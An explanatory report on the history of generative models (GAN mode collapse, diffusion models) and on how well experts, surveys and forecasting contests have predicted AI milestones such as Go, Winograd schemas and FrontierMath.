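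The most common failure in real GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. The two-picture dataset shows how this can happen. When the generator produces A and B equally often, the best discriminator outputs 0.62 for A and 0.29 for B. If the generator then trains for a long time against this fixed discriminator, it learns to produce only A, since A always scores higher. The best discriminator against that generator outputs 0.44 for A and 1 for B, so the generator switches entirely to B. The best discriminator then outputs 1 for A and 0.17 for B, so the generator switches back to A, never reaching the correct mixture of 80% A and 20% B.

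Goodfellow's tutorial shows a real GAN doing this on a simple dataset with several clusters of points. The generator produced one cluster at a time and switched to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it. With photographs, complete collapse was rare but partial collapse was common. A generator might produce many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

The students had worried about synchronisation, and mode collapse is partly a synchronisation failure, in which the generator changes too much before the discriminator catches up. The 2014 paper already warned about it. Early in training, however, the discriminator is usually too far ahead, which is why the non-saturating version was necessary. The students were right that running two training processes together would cause trouble, but it caused more kinds of trouble than they had predicted.

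Researchers found remedies, though these could be delicate too. One lets the discriminator compare each picture with others in its batch, so it can detect when the generator keeps making similar pictures. This worked well, but Goodfellow advised people to copy the published code exactly because small changes made the results much worse.

### Did better objectives help?

By 2017 there were many rival versions of the GAN objective, and their inventors usually reported improvements. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) at Google compared seven of them under equal conditions. They used the same network design for every version, tried many random combinations of settings on four datasets, and repeated runs from different starting weights. Reproducing the experiments would take a single graphics processor nearly seven years.

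Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A trained image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the average and spread of these numbers for real and generated pictures. If each picture had only one number, the FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the real pictures had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones had 5 and 1, the FID would be 1. A lower score is better. Because the FID compares spread, it penalises pictures that are realistic but too alike. But a generator that memorised the training pictures would get a perfect score.

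With enough computation for tuning and restarts, nearly all the versions reached similar scores. Despite three years of work on the objective, Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any version consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from the 2014 paper. This suggests that many reported improvements came from more tuning. The result doesn't apply to gains from network designs such as DCGAN, because they kept the design fixed. They recommended reporting the whole range of results instead of the best run, since the same settings could give very different scores from different starting weights.

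GANs did worse with text. The generator learns from how small changes in its output affect the discriminator. This works for images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can only be replaced with a different word. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) describes an attempt to compare text GANs fairly with an ordinary language model. The researchers tried up to 100 combinations of settings for each model and retrained the best one seven times. The GANs were considerably less stable, and their best results usually depended on lucky random starting values. Goodfellow was lucky in the same way in 2014, but many more runs would probably have succeeded on his task.

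### Replacement by diffusion models

A diffusion model generates pictures with one network and no competing network. To train it, a program takes a real picture, adds a known amount of random noise and has the network predict the noise. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A network trained with squared error blurs its output when it has to produce a whole picture at once. A diffusion model avoids this because it works in small steps, and later predictions start from a picture that already has some structure.

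Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) write in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* that GANs held the record on most image-generation tasks but captured less of the variety in the data, and that their training often collapsed unless researchers chose the settings carefully. These problems made GANs hard to enlarge or apply to new kinds of data, so Dhariwal and Nichol looked for an alternative. A diffusion model's training target stays fixed because the noise it learns to predict doesn't depend on a second network that is also learning.

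At OpenAI, Dhariwal and Nichol improved the design of the diffusion network, partly by borrowing components from BigGAN. They also used an image classifier to steer each step towards the desired category, which makes the pictures more realistic but less varied. Their best models reached an FID of 2.97 on ImageNet pictures 128 pixels wide, 3.94 at 256 pixels and 3.85 at 512. These models beat the strongest version of BigGAN while covering more of the variety in the data. Dhariwal and Nichol were testing their own method, but they recomputed the rivals' scores with the same code wherever they could. A year later, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) showed that diffusion models could make a similar trade between realism and variety without a separate classifier.

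Diffusion models were slower than GANs at generating pictures. A GAN produces a picture in one pass through the generator, whereas Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model needed at least 25 passes to match BigGAN. Researchers accepted slower generation in return for more reliable training and more varied pictures.

This is good evidence that the students had identified a lasting problem. In 2025 Goodfellow called theirs "a fair objection" and said it was a large part of why GANs are no longer the state of the art. But the students' alternative in 2014 was to count triplets of pixels, which could not have worked on photographs, and Goodfellow says nobody in the laboratory knew of a great alternative at the time. The difficulty of training GANs was a good reason to expect problems, but it did not justify skipping an experiment that took an hour. Anyone who had followed the students' advice would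 have missed the method that led image generation for several years.

Adversarial training survives as a component of other systems. Goodfellow said in November 2025 that many image generators still use it. For example, Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model from 2022, works on compressed pictures. Its developers trained the network that compresses and restores them partly against a discriminator, to keep the restored pictures sharp. Some researchers still work on GANs as complete generators. Turing Post's early 2025 newsletter *GAN is back* took its theme from a paper titled "The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!"

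## Which published predictions by specialists were overtaken early?

Of five predictions that specialists made between 2012 and 2024, two failed as worded. Yann LeCun said that no language model would ever learn a simple fact about objects on tables, and Terence Tao thought a set of hard mathematics problems would be beyond AI for several years. Rémi Coulom's ten-year guess for Go was about eight years too long, but he had hedged it. Andrej Karpathy set no deadline for a computer to understand a joke photograph. A panellist's two-year prediction about ambiguous pronouns came true, but it would have failed if it had covered three years.

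### Go: "maybe ten years"

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In May 2014 Wired published an article by Alan Levinovitz on why computers still couldn't win at Go. He asked Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, and added that he did not like to make predictions.

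Few people were better placed to judge than Coulom, who had helped invent the search method that all the strongest programs used. His program, Crazy Stone, had already beaten a top professional who gave it four extra stones at the start.

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, set out the specialists' reasons for caution two months later. A chess player has roughly 40 possible moves at each turn and a Go player can have more than 250, so searching every continuation soon becomes unmanageable. Judging a position was an even bigger problem. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces and their locations, but a single Go stone is worth little by itself, and its importance depends on which groups of stones will survive a long fight.

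They advised against judging positions at all. In Monte Carlo tree search, the method Coulom had worked on, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this many times. If random play after move A wins 73% of the time and random play after move B wins 54%, A is probably better. Go programs improved rapidly when researchers adopted such methods around 2005, but Schaeffer and colleagues noted that progress had since slowed. They expected programs to match the best players "eventually" but gave no date.

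In October 2015, seventeen months after the Wired article, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

Coulom's estimate of "maybe ten years" was clearly too long, but it allowed for an earlier win. If he meant ten years as a median and thought the chance of a win was the same every year, he would have given a win within 22 months a probability of about 12%, which is low but not negligible.

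Later accounts left out the hedge. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, wrote that experts had believed such a win to be "at least a decade away". They cite the Wired article and papers by Schaeffer and Müller from 2000 and 2002, but both papers were already more than a decade old by 2015. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, still describes the win as coming a decade before many experts thought possible.

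AlphaGo still surprised Go researchers and players. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that most Go researchers outside DeepMind did not expect a champion-level program soon, "for good reason". A Go player told Scientific American that the feeling had been "another 10 years or so", and that he had expected Fan Hui to win. Chou Chun-hsun, a former world champion, had lost to a computer on a small 9-by-9 board in 2009. In the European Go Federation's *In the "aftermath" of AlphaGo*, he says he knew that defeat was only a matter of time, but the result still shocked him.

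### How AlphaGo combined networks with search

A game of Go, with about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, has roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out promising moves, so the search had fewer branches, and another to judge positions, so it didn't have to rely only on playing them out to the end of the game.

The first, called the policy network, was a 13-layer convolutional network, the same type that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. It received the board as a 19-by-19 picture and gave a probability for each legal move. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

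They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, gradient updates made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without using search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 games for every move.

The second network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. At first it overfitted, because successive positions in a game differ by only a stone or two and share one result, so the network memorised whole games. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, which changed the errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

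During a game, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it chose the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One was the average result of earlier simulations through that move, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. The other was a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* was the policy network's probability for the move and *N* was the number of times the search had already tried it.

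Suppose move A has an average of 0.20, a probability of 0.5 and nine visits, and the constant of proportionality is 1. Its bonus is 0.05, for a total of 0.25. Move B has an average of 0.16, a probability of 0.2 and one visit, so its bonus is 0.10 and its total is 0.26. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the choice depends increasingly on the averages.

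When a simulation in AlphaGo's search reached a new position, the value network evaluated it, and a fast, weak policy played the game out to the end. The program averaged the two results and used that number to update the average value of every move on the path. When its time ran out, it played the move it had visited most.

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The version that combined a value network with play-outs was the strongest, but a version that used only the value network still beat every other program.

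As the specialists had said, nobody could write down a good rule for judging a Go position, but a network could learn to judge positions from examples. The specialists were therefore wrong to conclude that a program should do without a way to judge them. Scientific American pointed out that neither the search technique nor the deep learning tools were new.

### Did the trend in playing strength give warning?

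Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan for the best amateurs, with a separate scale for professionals. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, rates programs on a single scale, using their public games against people of known rank. On this scale, one amateur grade equals one handicap stone and the top professionals are at 9 dan.

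Two of the site's rules allow a rough extrapolation. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave the leading program, Handtalk, an 11-stone start, and Handtalk won two of the games. That puts it near 6 kyu. Crazy Stone's win with four stones puts it between 5 and 6 dan by 2014, about three and a half grades below the top. Programs had therefore gained ten or eleven grades in sixteen years, and at that pace they would have caught up around 2019. This estimate rests on only two data points, and the site warns that its data mix different rating systems and very different computers. But it suggests that the ten-year prediction was pessimistic even without a breakthrough.

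Progress had also been uneven. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs, according to computer-go.info. The new search methods changed that in 2006, and in late 2014 programmers began to add deep convolutional networks. A trend line drawn in 2011, in the middle of the fast period, would have been steeper.

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage counts this as one year off. If anything, Yamashita's date was too early, since Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks that anyone who repeated the extrapolation shortly before AlphaGo would probably have predicted a later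 date, though not ten years later.

Specialists also disagreed with one another. Early in 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Brundage reported this answer from memory after the event, which makes it somewhat less reliable. Brundage also says that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before anyone knew of AlphaGo's win. He knew of no systematic survey of expert opinion on the question.

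Brundage attributes much of the jump to hardware and effort. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more than any earlier Go program he knew of, and 15 to 20 people worked on it. He estimates that with a single graphics processor it would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. This comparison slightly understates AlphaGo's strength, because its smaller versions were tested with two seconds per move, while the rival programs had five. Still, adding hardware was enough to take the same program from amateur to professional strength. The earlier trend was based on small teams with modest computers, so it couldn't have been used to predict the effect of Google paying for a large team.

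### A photograph of Barack Obama

On 22 October 2012, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford and later a co-founder of OpenAI, published a blog post whose title ended "we are really, really far away". Krizhevsky presented the winning ImageNet network in Florence that same month. Karpathy's post was about a photograph. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) describes it as showing Barack Obama jokingly pressing his toe on a scale while a staff member, Marvin Nicholson, weighs himself.

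In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) listed what a viewer has to work out to find the picture funny. The viewer has to recognise that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, and identify Obama from very few pixels. The viewer also has to know that a foot pressing on a scale raises the reading, that Nicholson can't see the foot, and that the bystanders are smiling because they can. Karpathy was pessimistic because this knowledge is about physics and other people's minds, and none of it is in the pixels. He suspected that a computer would need a body and years of experience in the world to acquire it.

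About ten years later, in 2022, DeepMind showed that Flamingo, a model that takes in pictures and text together, could answer questions about the picture. Asked where Obama's foot was and what happened as a result, Flamingo answered that the foot was on the scale and that the scale showed a higher weight. Those questions hinted at the joke, but by late 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could explain it without such help.

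Karpathy's prediction can't strictly fail, because "really, really far" has no date and ten years may count as far. His suspicion about the body fared worse, since these models learned from stored pictures and text. A single famous photograph is a poor test, because Karpathy's own explanation of the joke had been on the web since 2012 and a model trained on web text may have learned from it. Later models can usually explain new pictures too, which is stronger evidence. No score can show whether they understand a scene "as you or I do", which was the question he asked.

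### Pronouns that need common sense

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If the last word is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test of common sense and named them Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. Because the grammar is the same in both versions, a program seems to need some knowledge of trophies and suitcases to choose correctly. People get more than 90% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

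In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that human-level AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One panellist named Winograd schemas, saying that recent results were in the 50 to 60% range and that in two years "we will not get 80, 90%", whatever techniques people used.

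This is a much better prediction than Karpathy's or Coulom's, since it has a number, a deadline and a stated level of confidence. The scores went as follows:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best entry in a public contest | 58% |
| June 2018 | Google language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| November 2019 | Facebook's RoBERTa, with extra training | 90.1% |

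The last three scores are on the same set of 273 questions, while the contest used a smaller one.

Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that about one year of the two-year prediction period remained, which puts the deadline around the end of 2018. The best score was still far below 80% then, so the panellist was right. The prediction would have been wrong if the deadline had been the end of 2019.

The phrase "regardless of the techniques" was the boldest part. The gain came from general language models, not from programs that stored facts about trophies. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI got the 90.1% by training RoBERTa further on about 40,000 new questions of the same kind. They doubted that it had acquired common sense, because datasets often contain accidental word associations that give the answer away. On their own questions, filtered to remove such associations,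 RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94%. The test the panellist chose was easier to pass than its designers intended, but the panellist was right about the two years.

### An object on a table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that language models would not learn how the physical world works. He gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it obviously moves too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text, because the information wasn't there.

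ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Its underlying model was trained only on text. When people asked it LeCun's question, it answered that the object would normally move with the table, and it could often add that a fast enough push might leave the object behind.

Taken literally, the prediction failed in less than a year. LeCun had said that no future model would handle his example, so a single success refuted him. A model can learn the fact without finding it stated, because people often write about trays of glasses, luggage in cars and cups on trains, and a network that predicts such passages well can pick up what they have in common. LeCun may still have been right that no one had written the fact down before his interview, though transcripts of it could end up in later training data.

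LeCun's wider claim was that text contains too little information for a full understanding of the physical world. One easy question can't settle that, because a model could answer it and still be unable to predict how a pile of dishes will fall or to control a robot that has to stack them. He has since left Meta to start a company that builds models of the world from video and other sensory data, and he hasn't changed his mind. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. That claim is harder to test than the one about the table, because it could still be true if a language model passed any particular test.

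### Problems for research mathematicians

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Specialists wrote the problems so that each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that is hard to guess and that a computer can check. The best models solved fewer than 2%.

Epoch had shown some of the problems to leading mathematicians. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, called them extremely challenging and said, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." One of his reasons was that hardly any relevant training data existed, perhaps a dozen papers for a given problem. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said that getting even one right would be well beyond what AI could do at the time. Both were describing a sample from the hard end of the benchmark.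 Other problems were closer to difficult undergraduate work, so Gowers's statement is consistent with models having already solved a few problems in the benchmark.

Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch got only about 10% when it tested the version OpenAI released the following April, a different model with less computing time. Both scores were much higher than 2%, but they covered the whole benchmark, so the gains were mostly on the easier problems.

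The better test of Tao's prediction is Tier 4, a set of 50 still harder problems that Epoch added in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, or two or three problems, and by January 2026 the record was 31%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

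The first and last of these scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after a review that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct solution is marked as a failure if the answer key is wrong, so the early scores may have been too low. But this can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, and the best model scored 5%.

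Some people also worried about leaks, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions. The January 2026 record, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, is somewhat reassuring because the model solved 10 of the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

Twenty-two months after Tao's comment, models had saturated a tier harder than the problems he had seen. "Several years at least" is inexact, but it would not ordinarily mean less than two years, so the prediction failed. His point about scarce training data was reasonable, and the scarcity should have held back a model that could only repeat known solutions. However, the benchmark tests just one part of a mathematician's work, because someone else chooses the questions and, as on MATH, only the final answer counts.

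## What did surveys of researchers predict, and what happened?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents' combined forecast for when machines would do every task better than people moved from 2061 to 2042. The 2016 respondents also predicted dates for narrower milestones, and many of those dates have now passed. They underestimated progress in writing, programming and mathematics, and overestimated it in robotics.

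### The four surveys

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues describe the 2016 survey. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group answered a question about when machines could take over every occupation.

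Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the next two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2022 survey went to researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, and it kept 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

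| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of automating all occupations by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

About one researcher in five replied in 2016 and one in ten in 2024, so the respondents may not be typical. Grace and her colleagues compared the 2016 respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied. The respondents had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and less experience, but neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected HLMI.

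Geography mattered much more. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it the same chance within 74. A survey with a larger share of Asian respondents would therefore produce an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey also probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

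### How three answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance of HLMI within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. It then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

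If three researchers give HLMI a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2047, the combined forecast is 50% by 2047, even though two of the three gave very different probabilities. The real answers were about as scattered. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that nearly every combination of date and probability was endorsed by someone in the 2022 data.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The choice of curve probably matters most for distant dates. People who were asked about fixed years usually gave no probability for anything more than 50 years ahead, so a date such as 2164 depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve.

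In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34. The two versions should give the same result, since someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years can answer "20 years" to one or "50%" to the other. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had a gap in the same direction. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts combines them.

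### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The thirteen-year change reflected a real shift in researchers' opinions. The questions were mostly identical, and Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar views to those from the original two. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the change was far too large to be due to chance.

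The expected wait fell by more than a third, from 38 years to 24. Revising a forecast after a surprise is reasonable, but this was a large change for one year's evidence. Much of that evidence was available earlier, since Google announced a score of 50.3% on the MATH benchmark while the 2022 survey was still open. Part of the shift may have come from researchers noticing progress that had already happened.

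The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved much less than the median, from 2029 to 2027. The median moves more easily because the combined curve is shallow. In 2023 the curve rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, an average of two percentage points a year, so if everyone had raised their probabilities by ten points, the median would have been roughly five years earlier. For the same reason, the latest median of 2042 is only a rough summary of opinion in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it more than 18 months later.

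### All tasks or all occupations?

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also take over every occupation. The predicted date for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but in the surveys it was 56 to 104 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates.

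Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the occupations version, people had to estimate when four specific jobs would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go, before they answered the question about full automation. Thinking about the hardest case may have made full automation seem further away.

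One of the four jobs was AI researcher. In 2016, European respondents expected it to be automated in 80 years, Asian respondents in 109 and North American respondents in 124. All three forecasts are far longer than the 45 years that respondents as a whole predicted for HLMI, even though a machine that does every task better than people would also be better at AI research.

Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 when they predicted HLMI directly and 93 when they predicted the automation of all occupations. The first two figures are close, but that doesn't make them right, since the extrapolation assumes a constant rate of progress.

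The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suspects that respondents chose not to think very hard about the question. Their answers give this some support, since a third said in 2016 that they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about when such machines would arrive.

### The 2016 milestones

Nobody can check the HLMI dates yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and researchers gave 20 of them an even chance of being reached within ten years. The table below shows nine that are now due and have a reasonably clear outcome. It also includes the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University developed Pluribus, DeepMind developed AlphaStar and Agent57, and OpenAI developed Codex and GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed DeepSeekMath-V2.

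| Milestone | Even odds by | Reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by then | Programs still played worse than people |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables, though not in a tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by then | A leading robot folded 30 to 40 garments an hour |
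| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | 2019, disputed | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, but not clearly level with the best |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023, disputed | Language models did well, but no agreed test covers most kinds of text |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 | Codex could write short programs from a description |
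| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not by then | Robots could build only simple models |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | GPT-4 got the top grade on a US history exam that includes essays |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 2050 | 2025 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best person got 90 |

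For each milestone, researchers had estimated the date by which AI had an even chance of reaching it. Nine of those dates have passed, and AI met six of them, counting the disputed cases. If the chances had really been even, AI would have met six or more about a quarter of the time, so the total doesn't show that researchers were too cautious overall. The count excludes the Putnam result because researchers expected that milestone in 2050, and counting milestones that aren't due yet would add only the ones AI reached early.

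The three late milestones all involve handling objects or, in Angry Birds, predicting how they will fall. The early ones involve poker, StarCraft II, Atari games, text or code, where a program can practise millions of times or learn from vast amounts of existing material.

Published code also makes the Python milestone easier than Grace and colleagues intended. They specified that the AI system would receive only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists at successive stages of sorting, and would have to write the sorting procedure from these. Codex had already learned from many published programs that sort lists, so it could succeed without working out the procedure for itself.

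The Putnam prediction was off by the most, about 25 years. If researchers thought the chance of success was the same every year, their median forecast of 33.8 years implies about an 18% chance of success by the end of 2025. So they considered the result unlikely but hadn't ruled it out.

Researchers also gave even odds that by 2059 AI would routinely prove new theorems good enough for top journals without human help. The 2023 respondents brought this forward to about 2045, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. By 2026, it was already a matter of interpretation whether AI had got even one such paper accepted, as the Planned Obsolescence blogger found when scoring that prediction.

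Some of the dates researchers predicted moved later as AI improved. Grace and colleagues compared predictions for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later, although the HLMI date had moved earlier. The later surveys repeated every old task, including any that AI might already have achieved. Respondents who had to say how many years a task would take couldn't easily reply that it had been done, and many may not have known that it had. Poker, for example, still had a future date in 2023, four years after Pluribus.

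### Other panels and other definitions

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The experts gave even odds that it would arrive by around 2040 to 2050, which seems to be much the same date as in the latest AI Impacts survey. But the older poll only required a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts requires machines to be better and cheaper at every task, which should take longer. If the two groups were comparable, the similar dates would mean that experts had become considerably more optimistic.

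The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reports that the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

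The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, meaning that most panellists agree before then that it exists. The experts gave this a median chance of 80%, and half of that is 40%, so they give roughly a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050. Without the assumption, the date for a 50% chance of agreement must be later than 2050, although combining medians in this way is only approximate.

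Forecasting what panellists will agree on is also different from forecasting what AI will do. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected when the institute reported an earlier result as a plain probability. The institute now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to judge in 2030 that AI most closely matches a rapid-progress scenario. An expert could be almost certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree.

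On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median predicted date for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In July 2026, the forecast on the site's question about the "first general AI system" was October 2032. If these figures refer to the same question, forecasters moved the date later during a year in which AI scores rose quickly.

One reason may be that the question includes a physical task. A single system has to pass a long conversation test, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car. Progress in language models helps with most of these tasks, but the date depends on whichever task AI masters last. A separate question about "weakly general AI" has no model car task and sets easier requirements, including Winograd schemas and an old Atari game. Its predicted date was August 2028.

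| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed list of tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |

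The definitions explain only part of the disagreement. AI Impacts' standard includes plumbing and surgery, which the institute's leaves out, so HLMI should probably come later than the institute's AGI, but the survey dates for HLMI are earlier. The groups also differ in who takes part and how the organisers combine their answers, so the gap between their dates doesn't measure how long any particular step will take.

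In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, 22.3% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

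## How accurate were forecasts that were scored against results?

Forecasters in the early 2020s usually underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, sometimes by a wide margin. Their forecasts for 2025 were much closer, with some too high and others too low. Most of the evidence comes from four forecasting exercises with about sixteen results in total, several of them for the same two tests.

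### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's group asked people on Hypermind, a site that pays for accurate predictions, to forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four dates, so the average participant stood to earn about $20 per question.

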